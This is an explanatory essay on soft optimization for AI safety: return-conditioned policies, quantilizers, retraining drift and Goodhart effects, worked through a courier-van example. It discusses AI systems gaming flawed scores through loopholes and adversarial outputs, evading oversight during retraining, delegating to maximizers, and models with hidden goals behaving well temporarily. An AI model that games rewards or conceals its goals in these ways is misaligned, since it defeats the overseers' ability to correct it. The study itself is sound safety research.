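The coverage α is a lower limit, across all possible starting situations, on how often the demonstrators earned exactly the target. The randomness ε is an upper limit, across all situations and actions, on how often a step departs from its usual result. The theorem also requires each reward to be subtracted from the target once it is received, as the Decision Transformer does.

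Suppose episodes last ten steps and one step in a thousand has an unexpected outcome. If demonstrators earned the target return in 10% of episodes, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If they earned it in 1%, the bound is 10.2 points, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum score. The bound grows with ε/α, the rate of unexpected outcomes divided by the share of episodes that reached the target. When the two rates are similar, most of the episodes that reached the target may have done so by luck.

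When ε is zero, the shortfall is zero for any positive α, and if the target is the best possible return, the policy is optimal. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the policies and their values are continuous at deterministic environments, even over repeated rounds of training. Slight randomness should therefore cause only a small loss. The cases in which a nearly deterministic environment produces a large loss don't contradict this, because their target return becomes impossible once ε reaches zero, so α shrinks along with ε.

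All this assumes unlimited data. With a finite number of episodes, coverage must hold in every situation the policy may reach. The bound on the additional error also falls only with the fourth root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many.

Coverage can also fail when outcomes don't depend on luck. In a deterministic example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, recast here for couriers, drivers start from either of two depots with equal probability. At the good depot, each point takes one choice that drivers make 10% of the time. At the poor depot, each point takes two choices that drivers each make half the time. The chance of earning k points falls like 0.1ᵏ at the good depot and 0.25ᵏ at the poor one, so asking for 5 points makes the poor depot almost 100 times as likely as the good one. On a 20-step trip, drivers from the poor depot can earn at most 10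 points, so only a request for more than 10 leads to the good depot. Drivers earn that much on fewer than one trip in ten billion, and the number of trips needed to see such a return grows exponentially with the length of the trip.

Cloning only the best trips suffers from the same shortage and also discards the other trips, which might have taught the model how to drive. Dynamic programming, the older approach in reinforcement learning, needs far fewer records here. It works backwards from the end, estimating the average return still obtainable from each situation. It needs only examples of each separate choice, and drivers make the high-return choice at the good depot quite often.

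### Stitching

Sometimes the data contain all the pieces of a high-return episode, but no episode that combines them. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with three situations, which we can picture as a harbour depot, a hill depot and a bridge. Half the trips from the harbour reach the bridge, where the driver always takes the wrong turn, and the other half go elsewhere. No trip from the harbour earns anything. Trips from the hill depot also reach the bridge, but there the driver takes the right turn and earns 1. A driver could also earn 1 by going from the harbour to the bridge and taking the right turn, but no trip in the data does this.

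An operator at the harbour can't usefully ask for 1, because no recorded trip from there earned it and the formula becomes 0/0. With a target of 0, the imitator reaches the bridge half the time, then takes the wrong turn because its target is still 0. If the operator raised the target to 1 at the bridge, a model that receives only the present situation and target would take the correct turn and succeed on half its trips. A model that also receives the history would still fail, because no recorded trip from the harbour took the correct turn. A plain imitator of many drivers needs the history to match them, but here a conditioned imitator that receives the history can't combine what different drivers did.

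In *Free from Bellman Completeness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) turned the counterexample into theorems. For any conditioning method that uses only the present situation and return-to-go, there is a deterministic environment, with data on every action in every situation, where the policy's return is at least half a point below the best possible. The proof uses two environments whose rewards differ but whose records of situations, returns-to-go and actions are identical, so the method cannot tell them apart and must fail in at least one. The paper also proves that a Decision Transformer with any length of history can fail to stitch, assuming that it responds to an unfamiliar episode with a mixture of the policies in its data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the inability to combine fragments as one of the method's main weaknesses.

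One repair is to learn the value of each action by dynamic programming, replace the recorded returns with these values, and train a Decision Transformer on the result. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this earlier method. In the example, driving from the harbour to the bridge would get a return of 1, because a driver who turns the right way from the bridge gets 1. Values also average over luck, so the gamble would get 0.5.

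However, dynamic programming can be unstable when neural networks represent the values. The network must be able to express every intermediate stage of the calculation as well as the final answer. Zhou and colleagues construct environments where the value network must grow in proportion to the number of situations, while a small conditioned policy of constant size is enough, provided that the data contain an expert episode. Dynamic programming can find good trips that are missing from the records, but it is harder to train, so conditioning has the advantage when those trips are already there.

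### The provable repairs of 2025

Liu and colleagues get some stitching without dynamic programming by dropping the rule that the target must fall by each reward received. At every step, their method sets the target to the highest return-to-go that any recorded episode earned from the present situation. In a deterministic world, the policy starts with the best recorded return, follows actions that can deliver it, and raises its target whenever another episode did better from the same point. They prove that, in this setting, it does at least as well as any policy that subtracts each reward from the target. The nodes-and-goal example in the original Decision Transformer work set its targets the same way.

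For the van at the harbour, however, the highest recorded return is 0, so the imitator still reaches the bridge on only half its trips. At the bridge, the target rises to 1 and the imitator turns the right way, so its average return is 0.5, while the optimum is 1. The target doesn't reflect the bridge's value until the van gets there. Liu and colleagues also give a version that looks several steps ahead, and prove that with enough steps it finds the best policy that the data support, which previously required dynamic programming.

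Their basic theorem needs a condition on luck, which they leave out. In the gamble, the highest recorded return is 10, so the rule always gambles and earns half as much as it would with a fixed target of 1. Their practical version replaces the maximum with a high percentile of the recorded returns, which can filter out flukes. With drivers who gamble half the time, the 90th percentile is 1 and the 99th is 10, so the 90th is the right choice. But in their maze test, where only 1% of the episodes contained the good half of the route, the 99th percentile succeeded and the 90th failed. The returns alone don't distinguish a rare good episode from a rare lucky one, so choosing the best percentile requires other information about the environment.

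Zhou and colleagues had already proposed building the missing episodes. Their method learns one model of how the environment responds and another of how the demonstrators act, then uses both to simulate new episodes. It keeps only those whose predicted return beats the best in the data and trains a return-conditioned policy on them. On their maze task, the best recorded return was 71.8 and the method averaged 91.5. The selection step could be a weakness, since the episodes it keeps will include some whose return the simulator overestimates. Zhou and colleagues leave stochastic environments as an open problem.

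*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts that targets and results will differ and measures the difference. Its theorem, which again assumes near-determinism and coverage, gives the result for n recorded episodes as

average achieved ≈ target + (H²/√n) × F(target) + a small bias,

where F is a random function that is smooth under suitable conditions. Smoothness makes a few trials at some targets informative about nearby ones. The method conditions on a safety cost as well as a reward, then adjusts both targets through cautious trials in the real environment. With high probability, it finds nearly the best targets while staying within the safety limit. This requires a measurable safety cost and trials that can do no irreparable harm.

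### How high to ask

A courier's trip has 1,000 steps, and the firm might ask for a return that drivers earned on 1% of trips. The bound from Brandfonbrener and colleagues then limits the shortfall to a tenth of the maximum score only if fewer than about one step in a million brings a surprise. No public road is that predictable. A real model may do much better than this worst-case bound, but the guarantee applies mainly to board games, simulated robots and other settings where the same action nearly always has the same result. In those settings, conditioning can reach the upper part of the range the demonstrators covered, as long as they reached it reasonably often. For the couriers, bad luck during a trip makes matters worse, because it leaves a high target with few steps in which to earn it, and this reduces safety as well as quality.

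By joining good halves of different trips, the van can beat the best single trip in the logs, but every step it takes still appears somewhere in them. If the operator instead asks for a return beyond anything in the data, a trained network will still output some action. In one controlled maze test from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the network fell back on what the demonstrators usually did. The theory doesn't guarantee such a harmless response, because α is zero for a return that nobody has earned, which makes the bound on the shortfall infinite.

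## How much of the safety bound survives conditioning

Suppose the imitator reproduces the couriers exactly and the firm asks it for a trip on which the target event G happens. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that this trip includes the bad event B is

P(B given G) = P(B and G) / P(G) ≤ P(B) / P(G).

The inequality holds because trips with both B and G cannot outnumber trips with B. The two sides are equal when every trip with B also meets the target. If the drivers cause B once in a million trips, the upper bound on the probability of B after conditioning depends on how rare the kind of trip the firm asks for is among the drivers' trips.

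| Target event G | Largest possible increase in B | Ceiling on B |
|---|---|---|
| Any trip | × 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Best 10% | × 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Best 1% | × 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Best 1 in 10,000 | × 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Best 1 in 1,000,000 | × 1,000,000 | certainty |

In the last row, the one trip in a million that met the target may also be the one that ended in disaster, so the upper bound does not limit that risk at all.

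In the red-light example, the ceiling was 0.5% / 1% = 50%. The imitator ran red lights on only 25% of trips because half of the drivers' red-light trips were not among the fastest 1%. Conditioning multiplies the rate of B by exactly P(G given B) / P(G), which can be less than 1. If B is a crash, and one crashed trip in 1,000 still finishes among the fastest 1%, then conditioning on a trip that fast makes crashes ten times rarer. Conditioning on speed makes harms that slow the van down rarer and harms that speed it up more common. The firm can estimate the factor for harms it has thought of, and the ceiling still limits the rate of those it hasn't.

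The support premise survives in full, because zero divided by P(G) is still zero. The frequency premise weakens by a factor of up to 1/P(G), which makes the record premise harder to check. A firm that has logged n trips without a death can be 95% confident that the drivers' true rate is below about 3/n. To show that an imitator conditioned on the best 1% kills less than once in a million trips, the firm must show that the drivers' rate is below one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million trips without a death.

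Even so, the ceiling is much stronger than a limit on KL divergence. Conditioning on the best 1% gives the imitator a KL divergence of log 100, about 4.6, from the demonstrators. A system bound only by a KL limit of that size could make a one-in-a-million event happen on 38% of trips. Conditioning can't do this, because it multiplies the probability of every trip in G by 100.

These figures assume that the imitator makes no errors of its own and that it samples each trip as a whole. In a real van, the imitator chooses its actions one at a time, and other people and the weather affect the trip between actions.

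### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built an agent on the same idea. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives an example of the problem she wanted to solve, in which a maximizer whose only task is to make money on the stock market has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

Taylor's quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as those people would take, by proxy score and samples from the top fraction q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, whereas optimizing as hard as possible might mean choosing only from bad apples.

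The base distribution matters as much as q. Nearly all random motor commands make a robot twitch on the floor, so a quantilizer that samples from them needs an extremely small q to get coffee made. If it samples instead from the commands of people who steer the robot by joystick and make coffee half the time, q = 25% is enough to do better than they do.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends Taylor's theorems. A quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators, so for any nonnegative cost, its average cost is at most 1/q times theirs. If the cost is 1 when B happens and 0 otherwise, this is the earlier bound with q in place of P(G). Because the theorem limits the average cost, it also covers harms of different sizes.

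Carey splits true performance into the score and everything the score leaves out. Let k be the most that the demonstrators lose, on average, through things the score leaves out. If those things can only do harm, then

quantilizer's true performance ≥ its average score − k/q.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee. For any strategy, all the hidden harm could sit on the action whose probability the strategy raises most compared with the demonstrators, say by a factor of 1/q. The demonstrators would still lose k on average, but the strategy would lose k/q. The guarantee could then be improved only by getting a higher score without raising any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. The quantilizer already gets the highest score possible under that limit, because it gives the full increase to the highest-scoring actions and drops the rest.

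The same reasoning gives no guarantee for a strategy that takes an action no demonstrator ever took, because the demonstrators' record puts no limit on the harm. Carey points out that this affects agents that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations. If the actions are steering angles, the demonstrators choose each exact angle with probability zero, so an agent that picks one angle can lose any amount. This is very pessimistic for steering, because a harm that occurs at 3.000 degrees probably also occurs at 3.001. The criticism is fairer when the actions are distinct plans.

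A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximizer, because that would be an effective way to score highly. MIRI answers that a quantilizer avoids this if its base distribution gives such delegation very low probability. Under the ceiling, it builds maximizers at most 1/q times as often as the demonstrators do. This limit is reassuring if the demonstrators rarely build maximizers, as with couriers, but much less so if they are AI engineers. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the sampling rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

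### When the score leaves out benefits

Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the score leaves out can only do harm. Carey relaxes this assumption in steps. If what the score leaves out can also do good, up to a limit c, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, which is 99c at q = 1%. This is because benefits can offset serious harms in the demonstrators' average, and selection may keep the harms and drop the benefits.

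Next, Carey supposes that hidden harms can't exceed c but hidden benefits have no limit. Then either the maximizer or the plain imitator has the best guarantee. The maximizer gets at least the highest possible score minus c, and the imitator gets at least the demonstrators' average score minus k. Any other strategy is a mixture of imitation and some other behavior, and in the worst case the other behavior loses c every time. The mixture's guarantee is therefore a weighted average of those two guarantees, so it can't beat the better one.

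If neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only exact imitation keeps a safety guarantee. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. Suppose the first action does enormous hidden harm and the second enormous hidden good, in amounts that cancel out at the rates the demonstrators take them. The strategy then does more harm and less good than the demonstrators, and its losses can be arbitrarily large, however slightly it differs from them.

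If couriers occasionally stop for ten minutes to report a gas leak, none of those trips will be among the fastest 1%, so the conditioned imitator will never stop to report one. The ceiling limits how much more common a behaviour can become, but not how much rarer it can become if most trips already lack it.

The ceiling on B is still valid here, since the theorem about exact imitation concerns average performance. The loss of an unlimited benefit doesn't matter to a firm that cares mainly about avoiding a set of disasters. It matters more for an agent with a broad task, such as running a company or advising a government, because ordinary human decisions in those roles can have very large effects, good or bad. MIRI also notes that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. The theorems are an uncertain guide in practice, and Carey's quantilizers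 did best on a task where the theory gives no guarantee.

### Selecting at every step

So far the ceiling has applied to one selection among whole trips. An agent that makes a long series of choices may instead take the top fraction q at each step. Selection can then make each action up to 1/q times as likely, so over T steps the probability of a whole trip can grow by a factor of

(1/q) × (1/q) × … × (1/q) = q^(−T).

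With q = 0.5 and T = 20, this is about a million.

Suppose a van starts 10 metres behind the vehicle in front. At each of 20 steps, drivers either close the gap by half a metre or open it by half a metre, with equal probability. They close it 20 times in a row, and hit the vehicle in front, on about one trip in a million. If the proxy score is higher for the smaller gap and the agent picks from the top-scoring half of the drivers' choices at each step, it closes the gap every time and always crashes, even though drivers make each of those choices half the time.

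Even a mild preference compounds over a long trip. If the agent drops only the worst 1% of choices at each of 1,000 steps, the factor can reach about 23,000. To keep the factor below 100, the agent can drop no more than about 0.46% of choices at each step.

The factor stays at 1/q if the harm at each step depends only on the action at that step, because the agent causes at most 1/q times as much harm as the demonstrators at every step, and therefore in total. Taylor's analysis of repeated choices makes an assumption of this kind. The assumption is reasonable for separate tasks, such as a series of unrelated parcels, but not for a gap that shrinks with each choice.

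Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposes a way to plan one step at a time without that assumption. The agent first defines the distribution it wants over whole plans, then samples each action from it given the actions already chosen. This looks like selecting each action separately when the harms of two actions are independent, and amounts to selecting among pairs when they interact. The van then closes the gap only as often as it does in the better whole trips, and the total factor is again 1/q. Return-conditioned policies are meant to do the same thing, since their target describes the whole trip. But the agent needs to estimate how likely each partial plan is to end in the top fraction, and errors in those estimates can also multiply along the trip.

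### Bad luck and desperate moves

Even with perfect estimates, a policy that conditions on a whole-trip target can exceed the ceiling if luck affects the trip. At each step it multiplies the demonstrators' probability for an action by

P(G given the trip so far and this action) / P(G given the trip so far).

When every action has a fixed result, these fractions cancel along the trip, as they did at the two junctions, and their product is at most 1/P(G). When results are partly random, the chance of G can change between one action and the next. If it drops, the next fraction has a much smaller denominator, and the policy acts as though it were starting again from a worse position with the same target.

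Suppose courier drivers are on time unless a bridge is closed, which happens on 1% of trips. When it is closed, they almost always accept being late, but 0.1% of the time they try to beat a train over a level crossing. Half of those attempts get the parcel there on time and the other half end in disaster. G is arriving on time, which does not seem extreme because the drivers manage it on about 99% of trips.

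| | Drivers | Conditioned imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the bridge closed | 1% | 1% |
| Races the train when the bridge is closed | 0.1% | 100% |
| Arrives on time | 99.0005% | 99.5% |
| Ends in disaster | 5 in a million | 5 in a thousand |

When the bridge is closed, racing the train is the only recorded way to arrive on time, so the imitator always does it. The chance of arriving on time rises by half a percentage point, but disasters become a thousand times as common. The ceiling P(B)/P(G) is only about 5.05 in a million, and P(B given G) is zero because a van that hits a train doesn't arrive on time. The ceiling holds for the recorded trips that arrived on time, since any van that raced the train on those trips got across safely, but the imitator doesn't always get across when it races.

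A firm that cloned only its on-time trips would get the same result, because the training data would contain no disasters, and every remaining trip with a closed bridge would show a driver who raced the train and won. The failure occurs even without asking for a rarer G, in any situation where the target has become very hard to reach and the demonstrators nearly always gave up.

One remedy is to cap how much the target can raise the probability of any trip. If the model can predict actions both with and without the target, the software can divide the first probability by the second for each action and multiply these ratios along the trip. If the next action could push the product above a limit, say 100, the van drives the rest of the way as a plain imitator. No trip is then more than 100 times as likely as it was among the drivers, so B is at most 100 times as likely, regardless of luck.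 At the closed bridge, the van would be late 99.95% of the time, as the drivers are.

Quantilization also has a version for problems with many steps and chance events, which compares how often each situation arises under the new policy and under the demonstrators. The agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty proportional to the largest of these ratios. In the bridge example, the disaster would arise a thousand times as often, so racing the train would incur a large penalty. Given a full model of the environment, a computer can find the best policy under this objective in time polynomial in the size of the problem, but few environments as complex as a city have such a model.

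### Conditioned generative models and retraining

Gillen observes that conditioned generative models act a lot like quantilizers, and credits Sam Marks, among others, with similar remarks. The case for building agents this way starts from an analogy with image generation. Adjusting an image until a classifier is as sure as possible that it shows a cat produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur, while a model that has learned what captioned images look like produces a normal picture of a cat when given the caption "cat". Similarly, an agent that optimizes the world for a score would produce a very strange world with a high score. Conditioning an imitator on a high reward is meant to produce a normal-looking world that also scores well, which people would prefer.

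According to the argument, such an agent has several safety advantages. It learns from records, so it doesn't have to break vases to find out which actions break them. The records also reflect values that the score leaves out. If the human operators never knocked over a vase, the agent is unlikely to do so, even where it would raise the score. The agent is also less likely to come up with new behaviour, including deception, cheating on the score and resisting shutdown.

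Designers can ask for a high reward in three ways.

- They can name a fixed reward that they would be happy with.
- They can ask for a percentile, such as the 95th, of the rewards seen so far, and raise the target as results improve.
- They can weight each trip by the exponential of its reward R, so that its probability is proportional to the demonstrators' probability times e^R.

Exponential weighting is the most aggressive method and the most suspect under the argument for conditioned models. It yields exactly the policy that maximizes average reward minus KL divergence from the demonstrators, the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Suppose ordinary trips earn 0 and a loophole that the drivers use once in a million trips earns 20. Exponential weighting multiplies the odds of using the loophole by e^20, about 485 million, so the new policy uses it on 99.8% of trips.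 Sampling from the best 1% of trips would use it at most once in 10,000 trips. The result depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. If the loophole earned 5, the exponentially weighted policy would use it on about 150 trips in a million.

To get past the best human performance, the proposal includes retraining the model on recordings of the agent's own trips as well as the drivers'. How much this can raise the probability of B depends on the target. With a fixed reward, repeated conditioning adds nothing once the agent always meets the target, and in a world without luck the total increase never exceeds a factor of 1/P(G), measured among the original drivers. With a percentile target that rises each time, the factors multiply. After n rounds of training on its own top fraction q, the agent can be q^(−n) times as likely as the drivers to cause B. At q = 10%, six rounds can turn a one-in-a-million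 event into a certainty.

Six rounds of conditioning on the top 10% select the same trips as a single request for the best one in a million. The single request would fail for lack of data, but each round of retraining produces plenty of new trips to select from. Each round also looks harmless compared with the previous one. The safety argument is strongest for a percentile target, because that corresponds to a quantilizer. But a quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution, and each round of retraining changes that distribution.

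Keeping a fixed share of the original human records in the training data, a proposed safeguard, bounds the drift only when selection is mild. Suppose half of each training set consists of the drivers' trips and the other half of the top fraction q of the model's latest trips. Each round then multiplies the share of a rare high-scoring trip by about 1/(2q), and the drivers' trips add half their own rate. At q = 75%, the share levels off at 1.5 times the drivers' rate. At q = 10%, it grows about fivefold each round, and a trip that the drivers make once in a million makes up 44% of the model's output after eight rounds. The human records delay this change by about two rounds compared with training on the selected trips alone.

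Another part of the safety argument is that new behaviour would become common only slowly, which would give people time to notice it and give negative feedback. This is partly right. At q = 10%, without the human records, the one-in-a-million trip reaches one in 1,000 after three rounds. A reviewer who then looks at 1,000 trips per round has a 63% chance of seeing at least one in that round, and three more rounds remain before every trip is of this kind. The reviewer must still recognise the trip as bad, which is easier for a broken vase than for a successful deception.

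The safety argument also covers only tasks that people can demonstrate safely, even if badly, so it suits tending a kitchen better than managing a smart power grid. Good and bad behaviour may differ only slightly in how the model produces them, so that a small change in training causes a large change in conduct. For example, if a model imitated people by planning three steps ahead with a human-like picture of the world, a shift to four steps might look slight but still lead to unexpected behaviour. Conditioning also does little about a model that has acquired its own goals and behaves well only for the time being.

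### Quantilizers as limited optimizers

A sceptic can object that quantilizers are effectively maximizers, because sampling from the top fraction p of strategies does about as well as a perfect optimizer whose answer is at most log₂(1/p) bits long. Suppose a pseudo-random generator produces a numbered list of strategies from the base distribution. About one in every 1/p of them belongs to the top fraction p, so the first such strategy probably appears within a few times 1/p entries. Writing down its number takes log₂(1/p) bits plus a small constant. Conversely, if the base distribution gives every n-bit strategy a probability of about 2^(−n), a quantilizer with q slightly below 2^(−n) does at least as well as the best of them. For p = one in a million, the limit is about 20 bits, less than three typed characters. The sceptic concludes that people who don't trust a superintelligence with a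 very narrow output channel shouldn't trust a quantilizer either.

The equivalence is correct for performance. But each number on the list points to something a courier might do, so the optimizer is in effect picking the random seed for an imitation of a courier, and the ceiling applies to it too. If the optimizer chooses freely from N strategies drawn from the demonstrators, it can choose a bad one only if at least one of the N is bad, which has probability at most N × P(B). With N = 1/p, that is again P(B)/p. For 7 bits, or 128 strategies, a one-in-a-million chance of a bad strategy rises to at most about one in 7,800, even if the optimizer is malicious. For 20 bits, the list probably contains a bad strategy, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

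The objection is stronger when the base distribution isn't human. If strategies are programs, a few dozen bits might specify one that carries out a long and dangerous search. No record shows that such programs are harmless, so P(B) is unknown and the ceiling gives no reassurance.

Bits are also a measure of capability. Gillen points out that −log q matches a proposed measure of intelligence, which is based on how small a share of random policies does better than a given policy. If the base distribution describes people, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 is very roughly as capable as the best person in a thousand, though Gillen warns against relying on this intuition. The agent may also cause any given harm up to 1,000 times as often as people do. Both figures equal 1/q, so a designer can't increase capability this way without also raising the limit on harm.

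### Choosing q from the quality of the score

If the firm knew the average hidden cost among its drivers and the most it could tolerate, it could set q by dividing the first by the second. Gillen objects that designers know neither number, and suggests measuring how reliable the score is.

The simplest case uses the average gap between the score and the true value as k. To estimate it, the firm could ask careful raters to judge recorded trips kept out of training, then compare their verdicts with the score. Suppose scores run up to 100 and the average scores are those in the second column below. The last two columns give the guaranteed performance, which is the average score minus k/q, for two measured values of k.

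| q | Average score | Guarantee if k = 0.1 | Guarantee if k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 70 | 69.9 | 69.98 |
| 10% | 85 | 84 | 84.8 |
| 1% | 92 | 82 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 96 | −4 | 76 |

The best of these choices is 10% with the less reliable score and 1% with the more reliable one, so the agent optimizes harder when it has better evidence about what people want.

Gillen's full proposal replaces the single score with a distribution over possible utility functions, so that the agent can be unsure about some plans and confident about others. It checks how much probability this distribution gives to the true values of the plans people usually carry out. Let ℓ be a limit on the average prediction error there, measured as a negative logarithm. When the agent moves to a new distribution over plans, the limit becomes

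error + C ≤ (ℓ + C)/q,

where C is a constant that keeps the cost from going below zero. The agent considers every utility function that satisfies this limit, assumes the worst one is true, and picks the distribution over plans that does best in that case.

With a limit on the average gap, the solution is always a quantilizer. With Gillen's limit, the solution sometimes also excludes the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy to trust. The van would then avoid the trips with the highest predicted scores and sample from those just below them.

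Gillen expects the 1/q factor to become more accurate as q shrinks, because harder selection favours plans whose scores are mistakenly high. For moderate q, it may be far too cautious. Gillen illustrates how loose theoretical limits can be with one that puts a digit classifier's error below about 16%, when its true error was estimated at 1.8%.

Testing on held-out trips gives tighter limits but can miss rare disasters. Suppose a death counts as a loss of 1,000 points and happens once in a million trips. It adds 0.001 to the true k, or a loss of up to 0.1 points at q = 1%. A sample of 10,000 trips has a 1% chance of containing such a death, so the measured k will almost certainly leave it out. Gillen's utilities run from 0 to 1, and on this scale Hoeffding's inequality, the standard one, leaves a margin of about 0.012 for a sample of 10,000. Dividing that margin by q = 1% makes it larger than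 the whole scale. Tighter inequalities help when the observed errors are small, but choosing a small q always takes many careful judgements.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) leaves open the related question of when a quantilizing agent can adjust its own threshold as it interacts with the world. Until someone answers it, the people who set the threshold will be under pressure to set it too aggressively. *Embedded Agency* describes the threshold as a knob that seems to improve performance as the operator turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Gillen concedes that a limit derived from the quality of the score is also tempting to bypass. If the couriers' firm moves from the best 1% of trips to the best 0.5%, its deliveries get faster the same day. The ceiling on the chance of a one-in-a-million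 disaster rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, but a trial of 1,000 trips would most likely show no disaster under either setting.

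## What happens when the quality score is a flawed measure

The quantilizer's guarantee subtracts a worst-case loss of k/q whatever form the errors in the score take, but how much quality the firm actually gains by asking for a rarer trip depends on that form. The general warning is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who said that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when people start using it to control something. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* credits the popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to Hoskin in 1996.

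Conditioning turns the score into a target by selecting on it. Let each trip's score U be its true quality V plus an error X:

U = V + X.

If the firm keeps only the trips with high scores, it keeps good trips and also trips whose scores are far too high by mistake. This selection doesn't change any score, but the errors no longer average out among the trips the firm keeps. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually overestimates what the item is worth.

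### Light and heavy tails

Two made-up scoring systems for the couriers show how much the form of the error matters. In both, true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first system adds an independent error, drawn from the same bell curve, to every trip's score. The second scores 99 trips in 100 exactly. On the remaining 1 in 100, the driver logs parcels as delivered before handing them over, which adds at least one point to the score. The chance that it adds more than y points is 1/y². Good and bad drivers log parcels early equally often.

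When V has this bell curve and X is independent of it, the trips that score t or more have an average true quality of

E[V given U ≥ t] = (density of U at t) / P(U ≥ t).

| Trips the firm keeps | Average true quality, bell-curve error | Average true quality, early logging |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Best 1% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Best 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
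| Best 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.02 |

A firm that compared the two systems on its best 1% of trips would choose the second. On the best one in 10,000, that system is nearly useless, because a score of 10 almost always comes from early logging, and drivers who log early drive no better than average.

Trip quality follows a bell curve, so each further point is much rarer than the last. Fewer than 1% of trips at least 4 points above average are also at least 5 points above, whereas 64% of early-logging errors above 4 points are also above 5. A very high score is therefore most likely to come from one enormous error. If the errors followed a bell curve too, it would most likely come from a mixture of quality and error.

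A quantity is heavy-tailed if its chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx) as x grows. Examples include power laws such as 1/y², log-normal distributions and, in practice, financial returns. Bell curves and quantities with an upper limit are light-tailed.

### What the theorems require

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of the results in both columns. They study what happens to the average of V as the required score t rises without limit.

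The gain vanishes, and the average returns to that of an unselected trip, under three conditions besides independence:

- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. For large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as one error does, so a large total nearly always comes from one large error.
- V has a tail lighter than X's by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

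The average of V instead rises without limit if V has a finite average and no upper limit, and if P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero, as it does when X follows a bell curve. That ratio stays constant for exponentially distributed errors, so they meet neither set of conditions. If such errors average one point and V follows the bell curve, the average quality of the selected trips levels off at 1.

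*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier forum post with the same proofs, adds that selecting on a score whose error is independent of V never does worse on average than not selecting. For any fixed error x, selection requires V ≥ t − x, which can only raise the average of V. "Catastrophic" means losing the whole gain from selection, which leaves the firm with the quality of a plain imitator. That would be a mild outcome for the couriers, but the conclusion depends on the error being independent of V.

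### Three ways to use the score

The firm can accept any trip that scores at least t, as a quantilizer does. It can ask for one exact score, as the operator of a return-conditioned policy does. Or it can weight every trip by the exponential of its score.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why exponential weighting is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Write π₀ for the imitator and β for the strength of the penalty, and define

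π*(x) = π₀(x) × e^(U(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀), so for any policy π,

average score − β × KL(π, π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy is π*. If scores never exceed zero and β is 1, e^U can serve as the probability that an output is acceptable, and by Bayes' rule π* is then the imitator conditioned on acceptability. A hard filter is the special case where each output's probability of being acceptable is 0 or 1.

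Exponential weighting can favour one output far more than a threshold can, as with the drivers' rare loophole. A commenter on Buck's (2022) post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* imagines a language model that produces a million ordinary sentences equally often, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence that scores 100,000. The chances below are calculated from that setup.

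| How the firm uses the score | Average score of the ordinary sentences | Chance of the adversarial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Score of at least 99 | 99.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Score of about 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Exponential weight, 0.0001 per point | 50.1 | 2% |
| Exponential weight, 0.00014 per point | 50.1 | 54% |
| Exponential weight, 0.0002 per point | 50.2 | 99.8% |

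The threshold keeps about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, so it makes the adversarial sentence 100 times as likely, the most the ceiling P(B)/P(G) allows. With exponential weighting, the adversarial sentence becomes the most likely outcome at a weight of about 0.00014 per point, when the ordinary sentences have barely improved. The commenter says that finding a KL penalty that avoids this is very tricky, if not impossible. But the table describes the best policy for the objective, and a training run that never samples the adversarial sentence can't reward it.

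Clipping removes the difference. If the firm caps all scores at 100 and uses a weight of 1 per point, the ordinary sentences average 99 and the adversarial one appears about once in 10,000 samples. Replacing each score with its percentile works similarly. With percentiles from 0 to 1 and a weight of λ, no output can become more than λ/(1 − e^(−λ)) times as likely, or about 100 times at λ = 100. Kwa and colleagues warn that such changes can distort the goal when true rewards are themselves heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards can receive the same penalty for a large loss as for an enormous one.

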